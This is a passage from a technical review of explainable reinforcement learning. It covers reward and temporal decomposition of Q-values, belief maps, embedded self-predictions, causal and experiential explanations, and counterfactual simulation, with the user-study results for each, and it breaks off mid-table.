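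The HRA agent never learned to land and tended to crash on purpose. Its bars showed that it preferred to leave the engines off because this avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Ending the flight quickly was a good way to avoid each penalty on its own.

### Explaining a controller without retraining it

The methods so far require an agent that learns a Q-value for each type of reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic, 2022) extended the approach to actor-critic agents by splitting the critic's estimates by type of reward. Its version of the soft actor-critic algorithm performed about as well as the original. The paper also introduced a measure of how much each type of reward influences the agent's decisions.

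Some operators can't risk changing a controller that already works. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) trains a separate network to predict the return a fixed controller will get from each part of its reward. One controller in the paper chooses the picture quality of each section of an online video. Its reward increases with quality and decreases when the quality changes or the video stalls.

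In two situations with very similar histories, this controller chose medium video quality in one and high quality in the other. LIME gave nearly the same explanation for both choices: recent transmission times, the sizes of the video sections and the amount of video already downloaded. The predicted returns showed how the situations differed, since high quality would probably have made the video stall in the first but not in the second.

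To train the predictor, Patel and colleagues replayed recorded network conditions, let the controller run and added up the rewards of each type. Some runs began with an exploratory action before the controller took over. Every run therefore matched the definition of a Q-value, and the totals for all reward types reflected the same overall policy. On recordings it had not seen, the predictor made smaller errors than two methods that simulated possible futures. It did so for every type of reward, for both the video controller and one that regulates internet traffic. It also produced an explanation in less than 10 milliseconds, while the simulations took 50 to 250.

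The researchers used the predictions to adjust the video controller's reward. With a weight of 100 on stalling, the controller often lowered video quality even when conditions looked good, and the stalling penalty was usually the main reason. At weights of 25 and 10, it did so less often, and the penalty was less often the main reason.

These explanations predict what will follow from an action, whereas the drDQN bars show the estimates the agent used to choose it. If a controller avoided high quality because it had wrongly learned to associate a harmless pattern with stalling, an accurate predictor would show no stalling, and the controller's choice would look inexplicable. That could help someone notice the mistake without showing what it was.

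### Splitting the Q-value by time

Knowing the type of a reward doesn't tell a person when the agent expects it. The Ms. Pac-Man forecasts of Towers and colleagues do. For each action, their network outputs the expected reward at each of the next $N$ time steps, followed by one number for everything later:

$$q^{\text{TRD}}_\pi(s,a) = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+1}] \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+2}] \\ \vdots \\ \gamma^{N-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+N}] \\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=N}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1}\right] \end{pmatrix}$$

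As before, all the averages start from state $s$ and action $a$. The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value for the same reason that the types do, so the agent can sum them and, like a DQN agent, choose the action with the highest total.

The drone from the start of this report could collect four coins by flying down or a treasure chest by flying up. If the chest were worth about 4.33 points instead of 4, the two Q-values would be equal:

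| | Down | Up |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| By type (coins, chest) | 3.52, 0 | 0, 3.52 |
| By time (steps 1 to 5) | 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.52 |

Splitting the expected reward by type shows which rewards the drone would collect, and splitting it by time shows when it would collect them. If someone worried that the battery might fail after three steps, only the split by time would show that flying down is safer.

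The network learns its forecast by comparing it with the forecast one step later. Number the entries from 0 to $N$, with entry $N$ as the remainder, and let $a'$ be the action with the highest total in the next state $s'$. The training targets are

$$y_0 = R_{t+1}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a') \;\text{ for } 1 \le i < N, \qquad y_N = \gamma\big[q_{N-1}(s',a') + q_N(s',a')\big]$$

A reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move, so each entry learns from the entry one step earlier in the next forecast. The last entry in the next forecast has no later entry to train, so it counts towards the remainder. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the total, as in an ordinary DQN, but this did not produce the right entries. Many different lists have the same total, so the network can't tell from an error in the total which entry to correct.

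A longer forecast needs more outputs, but the network can predict further ahead with the same number if each output covers the combined reward for a group of steps. With steps grouped in pairs, the forecast for flying down becomes 0.95, 1.76 and a remainder of 0.81, which is shorter but less precise about when the rewards are expected.

### Retraining existing agents

To pass on what a trained Atari agent had learned, Towers and colleagues used a procedure called QDagger. The new agent first learns from its teacher's stored experience, with a penalty for choosing differently from the teacher, and then continues training by playing the game. In one training run per game, with forecasts of 25 steps, the new agents scored slightly higher than their teachers:

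| Game | Original DQN agent | Agent with temporal decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The improvement may simply come from the extra training. But the results suggest that adding the forecasts lowers the score little, if at all. Forecasts of 5 to 25 steps worked about equally well. Training was about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because QDagger also has to run the teacher.

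The new agents' Q-values ended up close to their teachers' but not identical. In Towers's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, the new agent can be used either to explain its teacher or to replace it. Replacing the teacher avoids having to assume that the two agents decide alike.

### Reading a forecast

Dividing each entry by its discount gives the expected reward before discounting. As in the Ms. Pac-Man example, this is also the probability of a reward if the game has no negative rewards, because each reward is capped at 1. In one Space Invaders state, the agent was confident of rewards after 6 and 15 steps. It expected two more rewards from hitting aliens after that but was less certain when they would come, so their probabilities were spread over several steps, with the last reward's spread from about step 30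 to step 40.

Subtracting one action's reward forecast from another's gives a contrastive explanation that shows when the expected rewards differ. Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing in a Seaquest state. The forecast for firing peaked early, the forecast for doing nothing peaked later, and after that the two were the same. If the agent didn't fire now, it would probably fire a moment later and get the same reward. A reward difference explanation (RDX) would have shown only a small advantage in one type of reward, and a person might have thought the agent was choosing between a hit and a slightly less likely hit.

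The forecasts can also be combined with attention maps, because Grad-CAM needs a single output to explain and each entry in the forecast can serve as one. In a Breakout frame, the map for the next step's reward mainly highlighted the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. This makes sense because the ball determines what happens next, while the remaining bricks affect what the agent can earn later. But in a frame near the end of the game, the ball mattered more for predicting the distant reward than the immediate one, and Towers and colleagues could not explain why. These maps show what affects a prediction, which may not be what affects the agent's choice, as the road-sign example showed.

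### Someone has to choose the types

Splitting rewards by time needs no knowledge of the task, but splitting them by type depends on a person's choice of categories. This choice can change an explanation even when the agent and its rewards stay the same. In the earlier example, suppose the designer had divided the type with a gain of 6 into two types with gains of 3.5 and 2.5. The smallest sufficient set would then be 4 and 3.5, which total 7.5. Without the 3.5, the remaining gain of 4 would be outweighed by the loss of 5 alone, so the explanation would no longer need to show the loss of 2. The largest gain shown would now be the 4, followed by the 3.5 that had been part of the 6.

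A language model can help split a reward into components. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the code of the reward function, identifies its components and rewrites the code to return each one separately. The system then splits the Q-value by component and by time. A developer can check that the new components add up to the original reward, but still has to judge whether they are the right ones. Researchers have also trained networks to find a split when nobody knows the structure of the reward. Those parts have no names, so a person has to work out what they mean.

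Using both splits together also produces a lot of numbers. Eight types of reward over 40 steps, plus a remainder for each type, come to 328 per action. Towers had a language model summarise even the single-type forecasts in a sentence, because people without technical knowledge might not understand the charts. He later tested whether these summaries helped people identify an agent's goal.

### When rewards are rare

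Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finding the exit of a maze and nothing for anything else. With only one type of reward, splitting the Q-value by type just gives back the same Q-value. If the exit is 100 steps away and the forecast covers 40, splitting by time gives 40 zeros and a remainder that contains the whole Q-value. The agent may have learned a good route, but neither method can show why it turned left at a junction.

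A longer forecast would eventually include the exit, but Towers expects that noise in its many small predictions would make it hard to read. Rare rewards also make decomposed returns harder to learn from sample runs. Patel and colleagues point out that their video and network controllers receive informative rewards at every step, unlike agents in mazes, chess or Go, where estimates from sample runs can vary much more.

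### When the agent's estimate is wrong

A drDQN agent chooses its action by adding up the numbers in its reward bars, and an agent with temporal decomposition does the same with its forecast. The display therefore shows the estimates the agent acts on, even when those estimates are wrong. For example, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed people an agent whose "paranoid" reward bars predicted penalties for harming its own side, even though its policy would almost never incur them. Such bars will mislead anyone who reads them as a forecast, but they reveal a fault to a developer who reads them as the agent's estimates.

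Some errors are visible because an estimate falls outside the possible range. In Lunar Lander, the HRA agent had very large positive estimates for types of reward that could only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, it had produced small positive values, which the agent amplified by learning from its own estimates. In Towers's thesis, a summary of a Breakout forecast gives an expected reward of 1.03 at one step, although the agent can't receive more than 1.

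Other errors can cancel out. If the correct values for two types of reward are +3 and −1 and the agent's estimates are +8 and −6, the total is +2 either way. The agent will choose as well as it would with correct estimates, so its score won't reveal that the explanation's forecast is wrong. A researcher can find such errors by comparing the forecast with the rewards the agent then collects. Checking the foil takes more work, because the researcher has to make the agent take that action and then let it follow its usual policy.

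## How can an agent report the future situations it has learned to expect?

In a maze where the only reward is at the exit, splitting the Q-value by reward type or by time explains very little. But the agent could predict other things about its route, such as which corridors it will pass through. It can learn these predictions during training, from the same experience it uses to learn its Q-values, and have them ready when someone asks for an explanation.

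How much such a prediction explains depends on its connection to the agent's choice. If the agent calculates its Q-values from the prediction, changing the prediction can change the action. A prediction the agent never uses may still match the Q-values, either exactly or only roughly.

### A map of expected visits

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proposed a prediction that matches the Q-values exactly. For each action in each state, the agent learns a belief map, $H(s,a)$. The map has one entry for every combination of state and action, and each entry estimates how many times that combination will occur from now on, counting later occurrences less.

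The agent updates the map whenever it updates the corresponding Q-value. Suppose it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, where the action with the highest Q-value is $a^+$. The two updates are

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^+) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,H(s',a^+) - H(s,a)\big]$$

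The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each estimate moves. The map $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ has a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The two updates are the same except that the first adds a reward and the second adds a visit.

An agent moves through a corridor of three states with one possible action in each. The action in the last state earns 10 points and ends the episode, the other actions earn nothing, and $\gamma = 0.9$. After training, the map for the first state has the entries 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives $1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, which is the Q-value.

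Yau and colleagues proved that this always works if the agent stores its estimates in tables, every entry starts at zero, and each combination of state and action has a fixed reward. Let $R$ be the map of those rewards, and let a dot mean multiplying two maps entry by entry and adding the results. At the start, $H \cdot R$ and $Q$ are both zero. If they are equal before an update, they are also equal after it:

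$$H_{\text{new}}\cdot R = (1-\alpha)\,H_{\text{old}}\cdot R + \alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}\cdot R + \gamma\,H(s',a^+)\cdot R\big]$$

$$= (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^+)\big] = Q_{\text{new}}$$

The two therefore match throughout training, even while both are wrong. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimates for the first state of the corridor develop like this:

| Episodes completed | Belief map | Q-value |
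|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.225, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875, 0.45, 0.101 | 1.01 |
| Many | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 8.1 |

After three episodes, the map is a poor forecast, because the agent reaches the last state every time. But it correctly explains the low Q-value, since the agent has barely begun to connect the first state with the last.

A map can match the Q-value and still be a poor explanation. A map with entries 0, 0 and 0.81 would also give 8.1, but it leaves out the middle of the corridor. The belief map is more credible because the agent learns it from the same steps as the Q-value and assumes the same next actions for both. Even so, the agent chooses its actions from the Q-values alone, so deleting the map would not change its behaviour.

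The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, which start with random weights. Yau and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the map for a DQN agent, and the result is only an approximation.

### What Q-values alone cannot reveal

Yau and colleagues also argue that nobody can recover these expectations from Q-values after training. In their example, an agent starts at a fork, and each branch leads to another fork. On the upper branch, going up earns 2 points and going down earns 1. On the lower branch, these rewards are swapped. Without discounting, both first moves have a Q-value of 2. Someone who knows only that the start is worth 2 points can't tell whether the agent expects to finish at the top or the bottom.

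From this example, they conclude that post-hoc explanations of intended outcomes are impossible in general whenever an environment has more than one optimal policy. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that the Q-values are insufficient only for someone who doesn't know how the environment works. Someone who had all the agent's Q-values and knew where each move leads could follow the highest values from fork to fork and see that, after a first move up, the agent would go up again and earn 2 points.

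The argument also does not rule out learning from a finished agent's behaviour. Patel and colleagues trained their reward predictor by running a fixed controller, and a similar predictor could learn which states the controller visits. But such a predictor would show what happens when the agent acts now, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect in training.

### Blackjack, a balancing pole and a taxi

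That difference matters in one of the blackjack examples. Yau and colleagues trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of stored experience, then looked at a hand worth 7 when the dealer showed a 5. A simulation deals cards with their real probabilities whichever agent is playing, so it could not explain why the badly trained agent stopped drawing too early. That agent's belief map could explain it, because the map put too much weight on eventually going bust after drawing a card.

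When a properly trained agent had a hand of 10, its map showed that it expected to keep taking cards until it had a high total. The map peaked at 20 because so many cards are worth 10. Since a blackjack reward depends partly on the dealer's hidden card, the researchers had to add separate states for going bust, winning, tying and losing, so that each state had a fixed reward, as the proof requires.

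In Cartpole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Yau and colleagues divided the positions and speeds into 162 coarse states. A simulation from one exact starting position always follows the same path, but the belief map was spread over many more states. Yau and colleagues attribute the spread to the coarse states, because each one covers many exact positions that lead to different futures. The agent can't tell these positions apart, so the wider spread describes what it has learned better than the single path does.

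In the Taxi environment, a taxi on a small grid has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Early in an episode, the map showed several possible routes on top of one another, including the trips to and from the passenger. As the taxi drove on, these narrowed to the single shortest path.

Subtracting one action's map from another's shows which expected future states differ. In one case, the best and second-best actions led to different but equally good routes, the same ambiguity as at the fork. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was. The DQN agent's maps were fuzzier but showed similar expected outcomes.

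Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so a complete set of belief maps has 3,000 × 3,000, or 9 million, entries. An Atari game has far too many screens for this. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting concepts that people recognise instead, such as a pinned piece in chess. But a chess position's value isn't simply a sum over such concepts, so an agent would also need to learn how to calculate Q-values from them. Belief maps also add up visits over time, which is why the outward and return trips overlap. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, 2025) addresses this by predicting the expected outcome separately for each future time step up to a chosen limit.

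### Choosing actions from readable predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built an agent that does this. A person first chooses some features of the future that are worth predicting. In Lunar Lander, they include changes in speed and tilt, use of the engines, and whether the craft lands safely. One network predicts the discounted total of each feature after an action, assuming that the agent then follows its usual policy. Another network, the combining function $C$, turns these predictions into the Q-value:

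$$Q(s,a) = C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q_F(s,a)$ is the list of predicted features. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value, so it can prefer one action to another only if their predicted features differ. Reward decomposition is a special case in which the features are the types of reward and $C$ adds them up.

A network might use a layer labelled "speed" to carry some other information. The training procedure prevents this by training the first network only to predict the features and using errors in the Q-value to adjust only the combining function. Lin and colleagues compared the predictions with what happened when they ran the agent, and the prediction errors were small by the end of training.

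The predictions and the policy depend on each other. Lin and colleagues proved that, in a version that uses tables, the policy becomes optimal and the predictions come as close as desired to the correct values. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and it requires features that carry enough information to determine the Q-values and long enough intervals between updates of the stored copy that supplies the training targets.

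Over ten training runs in Lunar Lander and Cartpole, the restricted agents' final performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary DQN agents. Lin and colleagues also designed Tug of War, a strategy game in which two players send units along two lanes to destroy each other's bases. An agent with 17 features won almost every game against its training opponent, while a network with the same narrow layer but no features to predict never learned to play.

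### Dividing the credit between predictions

When $C$ is an ordinary neural network, the predicted features alone don't show why one action won. A large difference in fuel use may hardly affect the Q-value, while a small difference in tilt may decide it. Lin and colleagues assign the credit with integrated gradients, a method that earlier researchers developed for measuring the importance of inputs to a network. It moves in a straight line from the foil's predictions to those of the chosen action and averages how sensitive $C$ is to each feature along the way. The contribution of feature $i$ to the preference for action $a$ over foil $b$ is

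$$\big[Q_{F,i}(s,a) - Q_{F,i}(s,b)\big]\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\Big(Q_F(s,b) + u\,\big[Q_F(s,a)-Q_F(s,b)\big]\Big)\,du$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th input to $C$. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two Q-values.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per parcel, but only if it gets back to base. $C$ then multiplies the predicted number of parcels by the predicted chance of returning. The robot chooses a route with 4 parcels and a 0.9 chance of returning, worth 3.6 points. The foil has 6 parcels and a 0.5 chance, worth 3.0 points. Along the line between the two predictions, the average chance is 0.7 and the average number of parcels is 5. Delivering two fewer parcels therefore contributes −2 × 0.7 = −1.4, and the safer return contributes 0.4 × 5 = +2.0. These contributions add up to 0.6, the difference in value between the two routes.

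Other methods would divide the same 0.6 differently. If we start from the foil and change the number of parcels before the chance of returning, the parcels contribute −1.0 and the chance of returning contributes +1.6. In the reverse order, they contribute −1.8 and +2.4. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the agent's preference. All three divisions meet this standard. The total is a fact about the agent, but the size of each share depends partly on the method. When there are many features, the researchers shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation, using these contributions in place of reward differences.

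In one Lunar Lander state, the craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent preferred the main engine to doing nothing because of the predicted change in speed. It preferred the main engine to the left engine mainly because of speed and a safe landing, and the landing alone was enough to justify the choice. Firing the left engine would have made the rotation worse.

Other explanations revealed mistakes. A Cartpole agent correctly pushed left when the cart was near the right edge, and its explanation was that this would keep the cart within bounds. In the mirror image of that state, with the cart near the left edge, it still pushed left. Its explanation for this second push showed that it based the choice on the pole's angle and gave too little weight to the edge. Lin and colleagues suggest more training on that side of the track.

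A Tug of War agent lost its bottom base after doing little to defend it against a large attack. It had predicted that the alternative action would defend the base better, but it gave more weight to the damage it expected to do later in the top lane. Its mistake was to undervalue the defence, not to overlook it. It had probably never lost to such an attack in training. Its Q-values alone would not have shown whether the prediction was wrong or the agent had misjudged its importance.

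This method connects prediction and choice more closely than the others in this section. It doesn't make the whole agent readable, because the networks that predict and combine the features are both opaque. Someone also has to choose features that people can understand and that are sufficient for good play. Lin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help people, and leave user studies to future work.

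### Tracing causes from an action to its reward

A list of predicted features doesn't show how one leads to another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses causal chains to explain what an agent does, because psychologists have found that people usually explain events by their causes. Its action influence model is a diagram of the variables in a game, with an arrow wherever one variable affects another. Each arrow is linked to a particular action, since actions such as building a barracks and training soldiers have different effects.

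A person draws the causal diagram, and during training a program uses the agent's stored experience to learn an equation for each effect, such as how many soldiers the agent will have after training more. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes this as a separate causal model for every action. The StarCraft II agent in the study had four actions and nine variables, so there could be at most 36 equations.

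To explain why the agent did something, the program follows the arrows from the action until it reaches a reward. For example, building supply depots increases the number of depots, which allows a larger army, which destroys enemy units and buildings. For long chains, the explanation keeps only the first and last links.

To answer a "why not" question, the program compares the present situation with one in which the foil, the action not taken, would be the better choice. In one example, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model estimates that a barracks would make sense with three. The program answers that the agent needs more depots so that it can destroy more enemy units and buildings.

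### Testing the causal explanations on people

Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. One group saw only clips of the game. Another also saw simple statements that an action was likely to increase some variable. The other two saw causal explanations, one with the ordinary diagram and one with a more detailed diagram. After watching five clips and asking as many questions as they liked, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They got 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

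| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given ordinary causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or statements about variables (p = 0.034), but those given detailed causal explanations did not. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned a score of 8, so participants without explanations had learned almost nothing that helped them predict the agent. Even with causal explanations, participants were far from a full score. They rated these explanations as more complete and satisfying than the statements about variables, but the explanations had no significant effect on trust or on how well participants felt they understood the agent.

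### A good reason or the agent's reason?

A causal explanation can help people predict what a competent agent will do without describing how the agent decides. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the equations model the environment, not the agent's policy. The explanations therefore show why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. If an agent built a depot at random, the same diagram and equations could give the same sensible reason for it.

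The follow-up ties the explanation more closely to the agent by training a small decision tree to imitate its choices. The explanation includes only variables that appear both in the tree's decision and in the action's causal chain. The researchers compared how often the tree and the causal equations predicted the agent's next action:

| Environment | Causal equations, best version (%) | Decision tree (%) |
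|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| Mountain Car | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| Taxi | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 |

The tree is more accurate than the equations in every environment, but in Lunar Lander it is still wrong more than a quarter of the time. To predict actions, the equations also needed the extra assumption that the agent will act on whichever variable differs most from its predicted value. The equations' high score in StarCraft II shows that this agent's choices usually fit the causal model, but the user study used only this game. In the other environments, the same kind of explanation would more often give reasons for an action that the agent doesn't take.

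The follow-up also trained a recurrent network to predict which later action the present one makes possible. The researchers added this because they had analysed 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about StarCraft II agents and found frequent references to what the agent would do next. One person, for example, wrote that the agent would want a barracks so that it could train soldiers to attack.

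In a study of 90 people, these explanations clearly beat the earlier causal ones in only one of three tasks. In that task, participants chose their own next action to help an agent build something. They were right 81% of the time, compared with 50% with causal explanations and 46% with none. This may be partly because an explanation that mentions the agent's next step nearly gives away the answer. In the other two tasks, people did significantly better with the new explanations than with none, but the advantage over causal explanations was not significant.

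### A separate predictor for each source of reward

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted explanations that need neither a causal diagram nor any change to the agent. They train extra networks, called influence predictors, on the experience the agent collects. There is one predictor for each source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object. The predictor for source $c$ learns from the target

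$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

This resembles reward decomposition but differs in two ways. The predictor uses the absolute value of the reward, so a penalty of 1 counts as 1. It also assumes that the next action is the best one for reaching its own source of reward, as in the Hybrid Reward Architecture. A predictor for stairs therefore estimates how quickly the agent could reach the stairs if it tried to.

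In the simpler of two experiments, the predictors used $\gamma = 0.5$, so an object that takes away 1 point would have an influence of 1 if the agent could reach it on the next move, 0.5 if it were two moves away and 0.25 if it were three. A correct reward decomposition would predict no penalty for an agent that always avoids the object, so the influence is better understood as a measure of how close the agent comes to danger than as a forecast of harm.

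To answer a "why not" question, the system runs the agent's choice and the person's alternative to the end and compares the influences along the two routes. Alabdulkarim and colleagues assume access to a simulator or world model for this, so their learned predictors don't remove the need to simulate futures. A template turns the largest differences into text. In a small grid world, the text might be that the alternative route passes through "regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles" and that the agent's route "feels safer", though the word "feels" comes from the template.

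The agent never uses these predictors, so the researchers tested how well the predictors matched its choices. In the grid world, the action with the highest total of positive minus negative influences was the one the agent chose 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% where at least one influence was strong, and passed 90% when the threshold for "strong" was raised, so an explanation is most reliable near a goal or a danger.

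The second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with 15 predictors for outcomes such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and staying healthy. The combined influences differed from the agent's own value estimates by only about 3% on average, but they predicted its action just 73% of the time. One reason may be that the choice depends on small differences between actions, which a 3% error can hide. The diamond at the end was worth 50 points, while the other achievements were worth at most 1, so the total could be nearly right even if several of the smaller predictors, which make up most of an explanation, were wrong.

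### Do the influences help people predict the agent?

In the grid-world study, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a goal. In the first round, the researchers waited until each person had answered, then chose which objects were dangerous so that the answer was always wrong. Participants then saw the agent's choice with one of three explanations or none, and the same objects stayed dangerous for the next two rounds.

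| Explanation | Both later predictions correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 85.7 |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 66.7 |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 63.2 |
| None | 55.0 |

With about 20 people in each group, only the difference between Experiential Explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The dangerous objects are also named in the text, while people have to work out which ones are dangerous from the Q-values or the heat map. Naming the source of a reward is an advantage, but a much simpler message, such as "you lose points on blue squares", might have worked as well. About 81% of participants found the Experiential Explanations useful, compared with 48% for the Q-values and 32% for the heat map.

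The Crafter study involved 96 people in three groups. Alabdulkarim and colleagues replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that nobody could rely on knowing Minecraft. Trees looked like rocks, and zombies looked like ducks. According to one explanation, the agent collected wood in a sparse forest because in the dense forest it would have had to manage its health and avoid zombies.

After seeing an explanation of this kind, 72% of participants correctly answered what the agent would do or avoid next, compared with 28% of those who saw the agent's values and 34% of those who saw no explanation. Those who saw the explanation were also much better at ranking the factors that mattered to the agent. But some participants who did well still wanted to know the agent's goal and the rules of its world, which the explanations did not cover.

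These results look stronger than those from the grid world, but the researchers took the correct answer to the prediction question from the influence with the highest value. The predictors therefore supplied both the explanation and the answer. People who scored well had understood what the predictors indicated, but the combined predictors get about a quarter of the agent's actions wrong in this game, so those people's answers wouldn't always match what the agent would do.

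## How can simulation show what would follow from each action?

Before Alabdulkarim and colleagues could compare two routes with their influence predictors, a simulator or world model had to play both routes out. These simulated routes can also serve as the explanation. A program copies the current state, makes the agent take an action, and then lets it follow its usual policy. The program repeats this with the foil so that the two futures can be compared. This works on an agent that has already been trained, but it requires either a simulator of the environment or a world model, a network that has learned to predict the next state from the present state and an action. If neither exists, a system can instead retrieve clips of similar past situations.

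### Turning a question into a second policy

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues describe an agent that crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right. Each step brings a small penalty, and a step into the forest brings a slightly larger one. Falling into a trap or landing next to a monster brings a large penalty and ends the episode. A user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up.

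The agent's state is a list of coordinates and neighbouring tiles, which would make a poor explanation, so the method translates states and outcomes into readable terms. One set of classifiers turns each state into concepts, such as "next to a wall". Another predicts the outcomes of an action, such as "in a trap", and a person marks each outcome as good or bad. The agent still learns from the original states and rewards.

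The question concerns a whole course of action, so the method builds a foil policy. It adds a second Q-function, $Q_I$, to the learned one, $Q_t$:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

$Q_I$ gives a bonus to the actions the user asked about, and the simulated agent then chooses from $Q_f$ in its usual way. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer this to forcing the actions because the simulated agent can still depart from the user's route when that pays off in the long run. It learns $Q_I$ in simulation from the reward

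$$R_I(s_i,a_f) = \frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\, e^{-\left(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2}\big[R(s_i,a_f) - R(s_i,a_t)\big](1+\epsilon)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state in which the user asks the question, $s_i$ is a later simulated state, $a_f$ is the action the user proposes there, and $a_t$ is the agent's choice. The exponential shrinks the bonus as the distance $d$ from the starting state grows, and $\epsilon$ sets how strongly the bonus favours the user's action. $\gamma_f$ is a separate discount factor for $Q_I$.

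As printed, this formula can't switch the agent to the user's action. Moving up and moving right usually bring the same reward, so the bracket is 0 and the user's action gets no bonus. If moving right leads into the forest, the bracket is negative and the action gets a penalty. The bonus has to exceed the gap between the two Q-values, $Q_t(s_i,a_t) - Q_t(s_i,a_f)$. The method makes sense if that gap replaces the bracket.

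Suppose the gap is 1 at every step, with $\epsilon = 1$, $\sigma = 3$ tiles and equal discount factors, and count only the immediate bonus. The bonus is 2 at the start, 1.79 after one tile, 1.28 after two and 0.74 after three. The simulated agent moves right three times and then returns to its own policy, because the bonus is now smaller than the gap. If the wall is six tiles away, the simulated agent never reaches it, and the explanation compares the agent's route with a short detour that doesn't answer the question. Someone therefore has to choose $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ to suit the question.

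The last step is to simulate both policies for $n$ steps, translate the states and actions, and report what appears on one path but not on the other. If the world model gives probabilities, the method follows the most probable transition at each step, which can hide a serious risk. If each of ten moves has a 10% chance of a slip, the most probable path contains no slips, although at least one will happen 65% of the time. Comparing the paths as sets also ignores how often something appears. If one route crosses a single forest tile and the other crosses six, "forest" appears on both, so the report omits it.

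Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which in each pair better helped them understand the agent. Participants mostly preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers point out that the best single action in such a simple grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The survey included no task with right answers, so it measured preference rather than understanding.

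### Two futures side by side

A video can show what would follow from an action without translating it into concepts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows the agent's car on a motorway and a red rectangle marking where the car would have been after a different action. The alternative is the agent's second-best action. The program forces the agent to take it once, lets the agent follow its policy for seven steps, and then returns to the original state to simulate the actual choice.

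The program does this at every state in 200 simulated drives and can pick out the most informative pairs for a policy summary. It scores each state by how far apart the two futures end up in the agent's own estimate:

$$\text{importance}(s_t) = \big|V(s^{\text{chosen}}_{t+k}) - V(s^{\text{foil}}_{t+k})\big|$$

Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing states where the two actions' Q-values differed most. In those states, the agent had such a strong incentive to undo the forced action that the two videos were almost identical. This problem comes from forcing only one action. The foil policy of van der Waa and colleagues avoids it by favouring the user's actions for several steps.

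To test COViz, the researchers trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. Participants watched four scenes for each agent and then judged which of two behaviors it prioritized. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one kind of explanation. In the second, each of 49 people saw every kind except the plain summary. The table gives the mean share of correct answers.

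| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Policy summary only | 0.31 | not tested |
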